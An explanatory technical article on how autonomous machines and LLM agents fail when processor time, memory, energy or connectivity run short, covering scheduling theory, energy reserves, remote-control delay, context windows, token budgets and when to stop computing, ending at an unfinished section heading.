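# How autonomous machines fail when time, memory, energy or connectivity runs out

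## The four resources and the ways a machine can run out of them

An autonomous machine chooses its own actions for a time, without a person directing each step. Spacecraft, drones, driverless taxis, delivery robots and software agents all do this to some degree. An agent here means a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal in this way. All of these machines depend on limited computing time, memory, energy and network connectivity. Resource exhaustion means that a machine needs more of one of these resources than it has.

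The consequences depend largely on which resource ran short and how the designers prepared for it. A robot with a flat battery stands still on the pavement, where anyone can see it, while a software agent that has run out of memory may keep working at its usual pace without some of its instructions.

### A delivery robot and a software agent

According to Serve Robotics' annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*), the company's pavement robots leave a depot in the morning, carry food orders through the day and return at night to recharge. Such a robot needs computing time to keep recognising pavement surfaces, traffic signals and pedestrians, and to predict where moving things will go next. Each result has a deadline, after which it may be harmful or useless, as when the software correctly predicts a cyclist's path but only after the cyclist has arrived.

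Memory holds the robot's map, its recent sensor readings and the details of the current order. The battery powers both the wheels and the computer, so heavy computing reduces how far the robot can travel. The mobile network carries video to the operator, the person or team responsible for a machine while it runs. Serve's operators help at some road crossings and when a robot cannot find a way through. This is called remote assistance, in which a distant person answers a vehicle's question or suggests a course without driving it continuously. A lost link is the loss of the radio or network connection between a machine and its operator.

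A language model is a program that reads text and generates more text. Developers turn it into a software agent by running it in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request to use a software tool, for instance to search a folder or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. Developers measure the text the model reads and writes in tokens, which are each about the size of a short word or part of a word.

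This agent uses computing time on somebody's servers. Its memory is chiefly the context window, the maximum number of tokens a language model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical manual for its Claude models, likens the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens on most of the newer models and 200,000 on the rest. The task, the tool descriptions, every tool result and the model's own reasoning must all fit in the window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these agents, calls the window the scarcest shared resource in any of them.

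The agent's owner would not notice its energy use, since the data centre's operator pays for the electricity. The equivalent limits for the owner are tokens and money. The network matters more to this agent than to the robot, because a robot can still brake without a signal, while an agent whose model runs in a distant data centre cannot take another step.

### Stores, capacities and rates

"Running out" of time, memory, energy or connectivity can describe three different situations, which come with very different amounts of warning.

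Battery charge is a store, which means that use empties it and only recharging refills it. A store usually gives the longest warning, because the level falls steadily and a working gauge is enough to forecast when it will run out. However, a robot has to stop work before its battery is empty, because it needs some charge to get home. For Starship Technologies' delivery robot, Wevolver's *Starship Technologies*, a third-party specification sheet, lists a 1,260 watt-hour battery and over 12 hours of driving, which works out at roughly 105 watts. Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, a catalogue entry for a 2017 example, gives a speed of 6 km/h and a delivery radius of 6 km. At the edge of that radius the robot is at least an hour's drive from home, so it has to turn round with about 105 watt-hours left, a twelfth of the full charge. Hills, cold weather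 or a detour would raise the figure. The charge it keeps back is its reserve, the part of a resource that a machine leaves unused so that it can still reach safety. A robot that has used some of its reserve can still move and seem to be working normally, but somebody will have to fetch it, and Serve sends out an employee when this happens.

Memory is a capacity that fills up and can be freed by deleting something. A nearly full memory may cause no trouble for days and then fail suddenly, because failure depends on the size of the next item. An agent with 190,000 tokens in a 200,000-token context window has room for a short answer but not for a 15,000-token file. Advance warning therefore requires something to compare the space left with the size of the next item. Among Anthropic's models, only two older ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count of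 the space left in the window. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, so a context window, unlike ordinary computer memory, can cause trouble well before it is full.

Processor time and bandwidth are rates, so capacity left unused in one second cannot be saved for the next. A shortage can come with very little warning, since demand may jump within a second, and recovery can be equally quick once demand falls. Suppose a robot's cameras deliver ten images a second and its processor can handle eight (the numbers are invented). The backlog grows by two images a second. After half a minute, 60 images are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half seconds. At 6 km/h the robot covers 12.5 metres in that time, so its software is steering by a view of the street from 12.5 metres back. Engineers call this an overload, a period when work arrives faster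 than the processor, or the people helping, can complete it. An overload can occur even on a day when the average load might look comfortable.

The backlog also has to sit somewhere, and so an exceeded rate can turn into a full memory.

Confusing these situations causes practical problems. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes how the company restricts use of its models over the network. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is under the limit. The allowance refills continuously, and the refusal often includes the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic also caps each customer's monthly spending, at $500 on the lowest of its standard tiers. A customer who reaches the cap has no access until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit. Both refusals have the same error type. The spending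 refusal has its own code and never includes a waiting time, but a program that overlooks these differences will treat the spending cap as a temporary rate limit and keep retrying, possibly for weeks.

### Five outcomes

When a shortage arrives, an autonomous machine can do one of five things, or several in succession.

- It stops. The robot halts, or the agent's run ends with an error message.
- It is late. The robot brakes after the gap in traffic has closed, or the agent delivers its report after the meeting.
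- It restarts repeatedly, and makes no progress between restarts.
- It silently drops information, such as a camera image or an early instruction.
- It carries on with a wrong action, because it is working from old or incomplete information.

Stopping can be the best of these if the stop is planned. The fallback state is the condition a machine is designed to enter when it cannot continue, such as stopping at the roadside or returning home. For automated vehicles, the standard term is minimal risk condition. An unplanned stop may leave the machine somewhere dangerous, such as the middle of a road crossing. Designers can often postpone the stop through graceful degradation, which means dropping less important functions in a planned order so that the essential ones continue. The overloaded robot above could drive more slowly, so that eight images a second are enough. An agent short of tokens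 could skip the optional checks and write up what it has.

Restarts usually come from a watchdog timer, a safety device that restarts a computer unless the software regularly resets the timer. If the software freezes, the resets stop, the timer runs out and the computer restarts. This fixes many temporary faults without human help, which is very useful on a machine that nobody can reach, but it doesn't fix a fault whose cause survives the restart.

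Dropped information and wrong actions are the hardest outcomes to notice. An operator who doesn't understand the task can still see that a machine has stopped moving or sending messages, and can detect lateness with a clock. But a machine that has lost information still moves and produces output in the usual form at the usual speed. To catch the error, an observer needs either a separate copy of the missing information or an independent idea of the right answer, and people tend to delegate work so that they don't have to keep either. A watchdog timer doesn't help, because it only detects software that fails to reset it on time, and mistaken software still resets it. The evidence also tends to appear only after newer records have overwritten the ones that would show the cause.

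Designers often choose whether a shortage stops the machine or causes a silent loss. When a request is too long for the context window, Anthropic's programming interface returns an error, which a developer will see. Chat products may instead remove the oldest text first and continue the conversation.

A gentler method is compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter summary so that work can continue within the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that starts by default at 150,000 tokens. The model writes a summary, the software drops every earlier message, and the agent continues from the summary alone. The default instruction is to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", though developers can substitute their own. Compaction lets an agent continue when it would otherwise have stopped, but the agent may lose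 information without any sign that it has done so. That is probably a good trade for most work, since stopping halfway through can also cause problems. But if the summary omits a condition such as "do not touch the customer database", nothing in the model's context shows that the condition existed.

Shortages also spread from one resource to another. Suppose the delivery robot saves a log file for every trip and nobody deletes the old ones. At each start the software loads the list of files into working memory, and one evening the list no longer fits. The program freezes and the watchdog timer restarts the computer, which loads the same list and freezes again. The radio connects for only a few seconds in each cycle, so the operator suspects the mobile network. The computer never reaches its low-power sleep mode, so the battery is empty by morning, and a technician who looks only at the robot's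 final state will replace the battery. NASA's Mars rover Spirit went through a similar sequence in 2004.

### Limits and budgets

One way to control how much a machine uses is to impose limits from outside. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on defending agents against attacks that exhaust their resources, describes a typical set. Each run may make at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls. A single tool call may last up to 120 seconds, and the whole run must end within 2,100 seconds (35 minutes). Such limits interact. If tool calls ran one after another and each took the full 120 seconds, the eighteenth would overrun the deadline, leaving 382 calls unused. The system also reserves 10% of the token allowance for up to three recovery attempts.

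An outside limit can stop an agent that doesn't know the limit exists, whatever the agent is doing at the time. Foster's (2026) *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* contrasts this with a budget, which it calls "a constraint that the agent must reason about". A budget is a stated limit on the tokens, time, money or tool calls that an agent may use on a task. Because the agent knows the limit, it can plan, for example by using more of the budget on a valuable goal or choosing a method that uses less when little is left. Foster argues that plain limits act too late. By the time an operating system kills a program for exceeding one, an agent may already have run up a large bill or done something irreversible. He would like enforcement that predicts the overrun and intervenes beforehand, though he presents this largely as a research problem.

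To plan within a budget, an agent needs to know how much of each resource it has used. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a monitor that calculates this as a fraction of the amount allowed. For an agent that has used 40% of its tokens and 90% of its time, time is the tighter limit. The paper also separates the tokens an agent can control from those it cannot. If *B* is the token budget and *r* is the number of tokens in the input, the agent has only *B* − *r* for reasoning and output. An agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens and 30,000 tokens of documents to read therefore has 70,000 left.

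Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a working version. The developer sets a number of tokens for the task, and the model receives a running countdown so that it can wrap up its work before the end. The countdown includes only new material. In the worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three requests, each of which resends the whole conversation so far, and the countdown falls by 19,000. Compaction on Anthropic's servers frees space in the context window but does not restore any of the budget, which makes sense because the window is a capacity and the budget is a store. If the developer's own program does the compacting, the servers have no record of the tokens already used, so the developer must pass on the remaining figure or the countdown will restart from the full amount.

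This budget is only advice. Anthropic says the model may occasionally exceed it, for example when stopping midway would be more disruptive than finishing, and recommends also setting a hard cap on output. Using both seems right because they do different jobs. The delivery robot already has both, since an empty battery is a limit that software cannot override, and the calculation of when to turn for home is a budget.

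Everyday usage of "budget" is looser. In Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for its agent software, the word means a limit set from outside the agent. A run that crosses a limit stops with a message identifying which one, and any limit the user leaves unset does not apply. What the user sees can also depend on billing. For Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic explains that someone on a company subscription gets a "limit reached" message with a reset time, while someone who pays by the token gets no hard stop and continues to be charged.

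### Kinds of evidence

Different questions about these failures call for different kinds of evidence. Theory shows what a designer can guarantee in advance, provided the assumptions about processor time, energy and connectivity hold. Accident investigations reconstruct, often minute by minute, how one shortage led to one loss, but they cover only machines that somebody thought worth investigating. Incidents in robotaxi fleets show what happens when many vehicles need the same network, or the same few helpers, at once. Failure records for field robots and drones are the best sources on how often shortages stop a machine, compared with broken parts or bad software. Only controlled experiments, in which researchers create the shortage themselves, can establish with much confidence whether the shortage caused the failure. Studies of operators and users show whether anybody notices the problem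 in time and how many machines one person can look after.

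## Theory: what can be guaranteed with limited processor time, energy and contact

Engineers can sometimes prove, before switching a machine on, that it will never miss a deadline. To do this, they need a list of the processor's tasks, how often each one recurs and the longest it can take. Designers use similar arithmetic to work out how far a drone can fly before it has to turn back, and which decisions a remote operator can make in time over a radio link. The mathematics is mostly settled, and any doubt is usually about the numbers that go into it.

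### Periodic tasks and the 1973 bounds

Much of a machine's computing consists of periodic tasks, which the processor has to do at regular intervals, such as adjusting the motors 50 times a second. A task's worst-case execution time is the longest the processor could spend on it, not counting interruptions. Dividing that time by the interval, or period, gives the task's utilisation, the share of the processor it needs. A task that takes up to 4 ms every 20 ms has a utilisation of 0.2. If the utilisations of all the tasks add up to more than 1, no method can finish everything on time. If they add up to less than 1, whether everything finishes on time may depend on how the processor decides what to run next.

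Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, analysed two ways of deciding. In both, a more urgent task interrupts a less urgent one. With fixed priorities, the designer ranks the tasks once and for all. Liu and Layland proved that the best ranking puts the task with the shortest period first: if any fixed ranking meets every deadline, this one does too. With *n* tasks, it is certain to meet every deadline if total utilisation is at most

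n(2^(1/n) − 1)

The bound is 1 for a single task, about 0.83 for two and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows.

The other method is earliest-deadline-first, in which the processor always works on whichever unfinished job is due soonest. It meets every deadline if total utilisation is at most 1, so it can use the whole processor.

The proof for fixed priorities relies on the fact that a task waits longest when it becomes ready at the same instant as every higher-priority task. A designer therefore needs to check only that case.

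Liu and Layland made five assumptions about tasks sharing a single processor. Every task with a hard deadline repeats at a constant interval. It must finish before its next repetition is due. No task has to wait for another to start or finish. Each task's running time is constant, or at least has a known maximum. Any other work, such as start-up or recovery from a fault, has no hard deadline. They called the assumptions about constant intervals and running times "least defensible", but thought them valuable enough that designers should aim to make them true. The assumption that tasks don't wait for each other can also fail, because tasks that share data can delay one another. A low-priority task can even block a high-priority one, which is called priority inversion.

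### A processor that is 90% busy

Suppose a robot's processor has three tasks. Control needs 4 ms every 20 ms, perception 40 ms every 100 ms, and planning 60 ms every 200 ms. Total utilisation is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.90, above the three-task bound of 0.78 for fixed-priority scheduling. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling would meet every deadline, but the bound does not guarantee that fixed priorities would.

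Response-time analysis settles the matter by working out the longest time from a task's request to its completion. Buttazzo (2005), in *Rate Monotonic vs. EDF*, gives the formula, which designers solve by repeated substitution:

R = C + the sum, over all higher-priority tasks, of ⌈R/T⌉ × (that task's running time)

*R* is the response time, *C* is the task's own running time and *T* is the period of each higher-priority task. The brackets mean "round up", because a higher-priority task takes its full running time whenever it becomes ready during the wait.

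Planning itself needs 60 ms of processor time. In 60 ms, control becomes ready three times and perception once, and these jobs add 52 ms, for a total of 112 ms. In 112 ms, control becomes ready six times and perception twice, which raises the total to 164 ms. In 164 ms, control becomes ready nine times and perception twice, which raises it to 176 ms. No more jobs become ready between 164 and 176 ms, so the calculation stops there, and planning finishes within 176 ms of its 200 ms deadline. The same method gives 52 ms for perception and 4 ms for control, so every task meets its deadline.

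This is consistent with the 1973 bound, which guarantees safety below a utilisation of 0.78 for any combination of periods but guarantees nothing above it. Here each period divides exactly into every longer one, and Buttazzo points out that in this case fixed priorities are safe up to a utilisation of 1. It isn't enough for the longer periods to be multiples of the shortest. In his counterexample, with periods of 4, 8 and 12 and a utilisation of about 0.917, any increase in running time makes the slowest task late. For periods picked at random, he cites a statistical study in which fixed priorities typically worked up to a utilisation of about 0.88. A designer who relied on the 1973 bound alone would often pay for a faster processor than the machine needs.

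### When the work exceeds the processor

When the robot meets a crowd, perception takes 55 ms instead of 40, which raises utilisation to 1.05. The processor then gets 210 ms of work every 200 ms, so some work must finish late, and the scheduling method determines which.

With fixed priorities, the whole shortfall in processor time falls on planning. Control and perception use 150 of every 200 ms, which leaves planning with 50 ms when it needs 60. The first plan arrives after 285 ms, and each later plan is a further 40 ms late on average. Discarding any plan that is unfinished at its deadline would prevent the robot from acting on an old one, but here it would leave the robot with no plans at all, since every plan would still need 10 ms more processor time when the software deleted it.

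Earliest-deadline-first spreads the lateness across all tasks. Buttazzo cites a theorem that, in a lasting overload, it multiplies every task's average period by the total utilisation. Here, each task runs about 5% less often on average, but the backlog keeps growing while the crowd remains. After one second, the processor has 50 ms of overdue work, all of it due before the next control job. That job therefore finishes 34 ms late, a serious delay for a task meant to run every 20 ms.

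A third option is to enforce a time budget on each task. In one scheme Buttazzo describes, a task that has used up its budget for the period drops to background priority and gets only the time other tasks leave over. If perception has a budget of 40 ms, the crowd slows perception, but planning still runs on time.

The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, between results in the crowded scene, assuming the software finishes every job, however late.

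| Task | Intended | Fixed priorities | Earliest-deadline-first | Budget on perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Perception | 100 | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Planning | 200 | 240 | 210 | 200 |

Engineers have disagreed for decades about which behaviour is preferable. Goodenough (1992), in a newsgroup post titled *Real Time Scheduling Methods (Deadline Scheduling)*, recalled that two early popularisers of fixed priorities had first considered deadline scheduling, but disliked it because nobody could predict which task would be late in an overload. Buttazzo replies that the advantage of fixed priorities is smaller than people think. In one of his examples, the fastest of four tasks overruns twice, and the second fastest misses its deadline while the slowest finishes on time. Fixed priorities do guarantee that an overrun never delays a task ranked above the one that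 overran. This is useful for the robot in the crowd, at least during a short overload, because a late steering correction is probably more dangerous than a slightly old plan. It would be much less useful if the overrunning task were at the top of the ranking.

### Mixed criticality

The 1973 ranking orders tasks by how often they run, but the most frequent task isn't always the most important. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) approached this through a practical problem in aircraft software. Nobody knows a program's true worst-case running time, so engineers use an estimate. Vestal conjectured that the more certain they need to be that the program won't exceed the estimate, the larger the estimate becomes. They might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests for a minor function, but analyse every path through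 the code and count processor cycles for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

Vestal therefore gave each task several estimates of its worst-case execution time, one for each level of assurance from A (loss of the aircraft) to D (inconvenience). The designer checks a level A task using the level A estimates for everything that could delay it, and a level D task using the more relaxed level D estimates.

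His small example shows why tasks should then not be ranked by speed. A fast level B task runs every 2 units of time and needs 1 unit by the level B estimate but 2 by the level A estimate. A slower level A task needs 1 unit in every 4. If the fast task ranks first, it could take the entire processor by the level A estimate, leaving no guaranteed time for the more critical task. If the level A task ranks first, it finishes after 1 unit and the fast task finishes after 2, so each meets its deadline by the estimate for its own level.

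Estimates of the same task's running time can differ widely. In one of the three avionics systems Vestal examined, the longest measured times added up to 58.9% of the processor's time, while the times allocated for certification added up to 93.1%. Under the standard analysis, running times in that system could have grown by a factor of 1.07 before a task missed its deadline. With Vestal's analysis and a change to the scheduling, they could have grown by a factor of 1.70. The other two systems gained less, and he called the results suggestive rather than conclusive, partly because he had to reconstruct the different estimates from data collected for another purpose.

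Later researchers turned this into a plan for shedding work. *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (Guo, 2018) describes systems in which less important tasks use the time that important ones leave free, and the system may drop them when an important task runs longer than usual. Other versions keep the less important tasks running with reduced service. The literature is now large, and the fourteenth and final edition of the review *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026) is 114 pages long.

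The main objection is to the word "criticality". Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, argue that it combines how carefully engineers must develop a function, how important the function is and how confident they are in its timing. A function can rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, a wrong answer from a function may be dangerous while a late one is harmless, and then a high safety level is a poor reason to protect its deadline. Another function may matter little for safety but a great deal to the business.

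They also question whether more confidence always means a larger estimate. They accept that sound code analysis gives larger estimates than simple testing. Testing can miss the worst case, while analysis has come within 20% of the longest observed time on some processors and overshot it by 100% or more on others. They think the relationship is unclear for statistical methods and for methods that mix testing with analysis. They propose using Vestal's model to show that software with less rigorous timing evidence cannot disturb the software that needs the most rigorous evidence, which is a more modest use than dropping tasks by rank.

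The robot in the crowd illustrates the first objection. A designer could label planning as the least critical task and suspend it, which would reduce utilisation to a comfortable 0.75. The robot would still detect the crowd and steer accurately, but it would be following a plan made before the crowd appeared.

### Doing part of the work

Imprecise computation avoids some of this difficulty by dividing a task into a mandatory part, which produces a usable answer, and an optional part, which improves it. Suppose planning needs 30 ms to find a safe path and another 30 ms to make the path shorter and smoother. In the crowd, the processor has 50 ms for planning in each 200 ms period. It can complete the mandatory part and 20 ms of the optional part, so the robot gets a slightly clumsy plan on time. If only the mandatory part is counted, utilisation is 0.90, so the guarantee still holds during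 the overload.

Stopping a computation early works only for methods whose unfinished answers are useful. A route planner that improves an existing path is suitable, but a program that produces nothing until its last step has no part that can be skipped. Someone also has to decide which improvements matter most. In *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions*, Buttazzo, Spuri and Sensini gave each task an importance value as well as a deadline, and judged scheduling methods by the total value of the tasks that finished on time.

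Perception software can save time by processing fewer images, but it may then miss objects at dangerous moments. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, cut a video stream from 30 images a second to 5 and counted how many objects the software still detected. The loss was usually small, but it was large when the car was steering sharply and when pedestrians were walking nearby. Their system therefore chooses which images, and which regions of them, to process based on the traffic situation. A fixed rule such as "skip every other image when busy" would be simpler to analyse but, on this evidence, more dangerous.

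### Why learned components strain the assumptions

All of these methods need a believable upper limit on running time. Engineers can often find one for a short motor-control program, but this is harder for software that includes neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, survey the problem of guaranteeing running times in driverless vehicles and conclude that engineers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines. Running time depends on the number of objects in view, the density of the laser-scanner data, the complexity of the scene and what else the hardware is doing. A limit that covers every case is too pessimistic to be useful, while the longest measured time plus a margin may be too low.

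This problem isn't inherent to neural networks, many of which do the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given size. Liu and colleagues found that one object detector, SSD, always does the same amount of work because it resizes every image to a fixed size. With another, Faster R-CNN, the work varies, and some small images take more work than larger ones because of the way it resizes them. Shrinking the input therefore doesn't reliably reduce the running time.

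Running several networks together caused more of the delay. Liu and colleagues ran three on separate graphics processors, fed them more than 4,800 road images at 30 a second and merged the outputs. The merged outputs were delayed by much more than the variation in the individual networks could explain, because some parts of the software were working on old images from the queue. A notable share were 10 to 15 images behind, or a third to half a second. The 1973 results also assume that urgent work can interrupt a job already in progress, which is not possible on graphics processors.

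Robots that run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, also show a mix of steady and unsteady timing. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), one such model was fairly steady, averaging 61.6 ms over 620 runs with a variation of about 6 ms. The camera added about 50 ms before the model received an image, and the robot took another 15 ms to start moving after a command, so the model accounted for roughly half of the delay from image to movement. A model's running time also depends on the hardware. *DEFLECT* (2026) reports 57 ms for a model on one graphics card and 152 ms for the same model on a cheaper one.

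Even steady timing measurements don't guarantee that every run will finish on time. If 620 independent runs all finished within some limit, the true rate of overruns could still be as high as about 1 in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level. A robot that ran the model ten times a second could then overrun about every 20 seconds. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026), which describes a driving computer, acknowledges that its timings come only from stationary and defined scenarios, predicts more variation as the number of objects and lanes grows, and gives no strict upper limit.

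Yano and Azumi suggest splitting the running time into two parts. The part that depends on the scene should be an explicit function of it, for instance of the number of detected objects, and only the remaining variation should be modelled as random. This seems right, because a crowd slows the processing of every image for minutes at a time, rather than slowing images at random. A probability averaged over a whole day's driving would make a long run of missed deadlines look very unlikely.

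They also want the guarantee to apply to the fallback state instead of the main software. If the main software will occasionally be late, the vehicle must detect delays early and always have enough processor time for an emergency stop. Autoware, an open-source driving system, keeps duplicates of the software needed for this, some on a second computer. A designer can hope to put a firm limit on the running time of a simple stopping routine, even if this is impossible for the software that recognises pedestrians.

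### Enough energy to get home

The energy rule is simpler. A machine must turn back while its remaining charge still covers the return journey plus a reserve:

remaining energy ≥ power × distance home ÷ speed over the ground + reserve

A drone 3 km from home draws 200 W and flies at 10 m/s through the air. In still air, the return takes 300 seconds and uses 16.7 Wh. Into a 5 m/s headwind, the drone covers only 5 m of ground each second, so the return takes 600 seconds and uses 33.3 Wh. An 8 m/s headwind raises the energy needed to 83.3 Wh, and in a 10 m/s headwind the drone can't get home unless it flies faster.

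The energy used on the outward journey is a poor guide to the energy needed for the return. If the same 5 m/s wind was behind the drone on the way out, it covered the 3 km in 200 seconds and used 11.1 Wh. Software that assumed the return would use the same amount would underestimate it by a factor of three. A rule of turning back at half charge fails for the same reason.

The size of the reserve determines which unexpected conditions the drone can survive. Suppose the designer plans for still air and adds a reserve of 10 Wh, so that the drone turns round with 26.7 Wh left. That is enough for 480 seconds of flight, so the drone can get home against a headwind of up to 3.75 m/s. If the wind rises to 5 m/s just as it turns, it will come down 600 m short. A reserve expressed as "10 Wh" or "20%" doesn't show how much wind the drone can handle, so it would be better to calculate the reserve from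 the strongest wind it is supposed to handle, then allow for landing, an ageing battery and errors in the charge gauge.

As with processor time, the rule is only as reliable as its worst-case figure. But the drone can recalculate throughout the flight using the wind it actually meets, and it usually has minutes to change its plan, while a processor that has just received a crowded image has milliseconds.

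### What a remote controller can do in time

Designers could avoid some of these limits by leaving decisions to a person or a larger computer elsewhere. The system must then capture and send the picture, decide what to do, return the command and carry it out, all before the deadline.

If video takes 150 ms to reach a remote driver, the driver takes one second to react and the command takes 50 ms to return, the vehicle begins to brake 1.2 seconds late. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 17 m and a delivery robot at 6 km/h travels 2 m. The same connection may therefore be adequate for the robot but too slow for the car, and reducing speed is one way to make a poor connection safer.

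Delay can also make continuous steering unstable. A controller that receives an old position keeps correcting an error that is already gone, so the machine overshoots. In the simplest textbook case, the controller corrects in proportion to the error measured *τ* seconds earlier, at a rate of *k* per second. The swings grow instead of dying away once *k* × *τ* exceeds about 1.57. A delay of 1.2 seconds therefore limits *k* to about 1.3, and good control needs a much lower *k*. For a vehicle on the Moon steered from Earth, the signal's round trip alone takes about 2.6 seconds, which limits *k* to about 0.6. Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so people on Earth can send a rover a plan for the day but cannot steer it.

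A machine waiting for an answer can either stop or keep moving. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) compares the two for robots whose own models are slow. A robot that stops loses time, while one that keeps moving receives an answer based on an earlier observation. *VLALagBench* (2026) uses idle time and out-of-date observations to predict whether a robot will succeed at a given delay. Both papers deal with computing delay, but radio delay affects the control loop in the same way.

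A machine cannot distinguish a late message from one that will never arrive, so it has to choose how long to wait before it declares the link lost. Suppose commands arrive ten times a second and the network loses 5% of them at random. A car that stops after three missing commands in a row will make a needless stop about every 14 minutes. If it waits for five, the interval rises to about 94 hours, but the car travels for another 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 m at 50 km/h, without instructions. Real losses are rarely so random. A vehicle that passes behind a building may lose every message for several seconds, so long gaps occur more often than this calculation predicts.

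Functions with a deadline shorter than the loop, such as balance or emergency braking, therefore have to stay on the machine. So does the fallback state, since the machine will need it when the link has gone. Remote assistance suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to go round a parked lorry, provided the machine can wait safely until a person is free to answer. A delivery robot uses very little energy waiting on the pavement, but a drone hovering at 200 W uses 16.7 Wh in a five-minute wait, as much as the 3 km flight home in still air.

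## Theory: deciding when to stop thinking and act

Delay hurts a machine's performance whether the machine is waiting for a remote operator or for its own software to finish planning. Scheduling theory usually takes the length of each task as given. But a search for a better route can run for two seconds or two minutes, and a software agent can keep checking its work for as long as someone pays for the computing time, so either the designer or the machine has to decide when to stop.

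### Bounded rationality

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person compares all the available actions and chooses the one with the best expected result. Herbert Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that this requires the person to know every possible outcome, put a value on each and estimate its probability. He saw no evidence that anybody does this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed treating limited computing ability as a constraint on choice, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can do. This idea later became known as bounded rationality.

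Simon used chess as an example. He estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a game (eight by each player) can unfold in about 10^24 ways. A computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 30 million years to examine them all. But a player can look for a good move instead of the best one by choosing a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

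A chooser of this kind needs an aspiration level, a standard that an option must reach to be acceptable. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon suggested that the level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He also worked out that the seller's ideal level on any day equals the price they can expect if they refuse that day's offers and continue to choose well. Calculating it requires the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers rarely have, so Simon expected them to start high and adjust.

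### The value of computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to machines. They treated each piece of computation as an action with a cost and a benefit:

value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the action chosen now − cost of the delay

A machine should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and other resources the computation uses. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which needs 150 seconds, or route B, which has a 25% chance of needing 130 seconds and otherwise needs 170. Route B averages 160 seconds, so without further computation the robot should take A. If it first works out how long B will take, it will choose B a quarter of the time and A the rest, for an average of 145 seconds. The robot should therefore do the computation if it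 takes less than 5 seconds.

*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two kinds of computation to avoid, those that take more time than their benefit justifies and those that cannot change the decision. If route B could only take between 155 and 165 seconds, a more exact figure would be useless however quickly the robot obtained it, because the robot would still take route A.

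A machine that judges computations one at a time can also stop too soon. For example, a robot might take a shortcut with two gates only if it knows that both are open. Checking one gate alone can't change its route, so each check seems worthless, even though checking both may be well worthwhile.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Stopping early is only useful if the machine has an answer to act on. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that returns an answer whenever it is interrupted, with answers that improve predictably as it runs. The machine can also suspend and resume the method with little overhead.

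Their example was a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must identify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. With an anytime algorithm, it can make a rough guess when objects arrive close together and spend longer on each one when they are far apart.

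A performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer as a function of computing time. Many profiles show diminishing returns, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Others stay flat until the method finishes and then jump to their final value. When several tasks have diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's scheduling rule repeatedly gives the next slice of time to the task whose answer is improving fastest, among those whose deadlines haven't passed.

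### Finding the stopping time

Suppose roadworks block the delivery robot's path. It already knows a detour that takes 180 seconds, and it can stand still and search for a shorter one. After *t* seconds of planning, the expected length of its best detour, in seconds, is

120 + 60e^(−t/5)

This invented profile starts at 180 seconds and approaches 120. Each second of planning also delays the delivery by a second, so planning for *t* seconds gives a total delay of *t* + 120 + 60e^(−t/5) seconds.

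| Planning time (s) | Expected detour (s) | Total delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180.0 | 180.0 |
| 5 | 142.1 | 147.1 |
| 10 | 128.1 | 138.1 |
| 12.4 | 125.0 | 137.4 |
| 20 | 121.1 | 141.1 |
| 30 | 120.1 | 150.1 |

The robot should ideally stop planning when another second of planning would shorten the detour by one second. Dean and Boddy derive the same rule for cases where only the total of thinking and acting time matters. After *t* seconds of planning, the detour is shrinking by 12e^(−t/5) seconds per second of planning, which equals 1 when *t* = 5 ln 12, or about 12.4 seconds. If the robot were blocking a busy pavement and the designer counted each second of waiting as five, the best stopping time would be 4.4 seconds.

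The total changes little near its minimum. Stopping anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds adds less than a second to the delay, so the robot doesn't need a very precise stopping rule.

### When the profile is wrong

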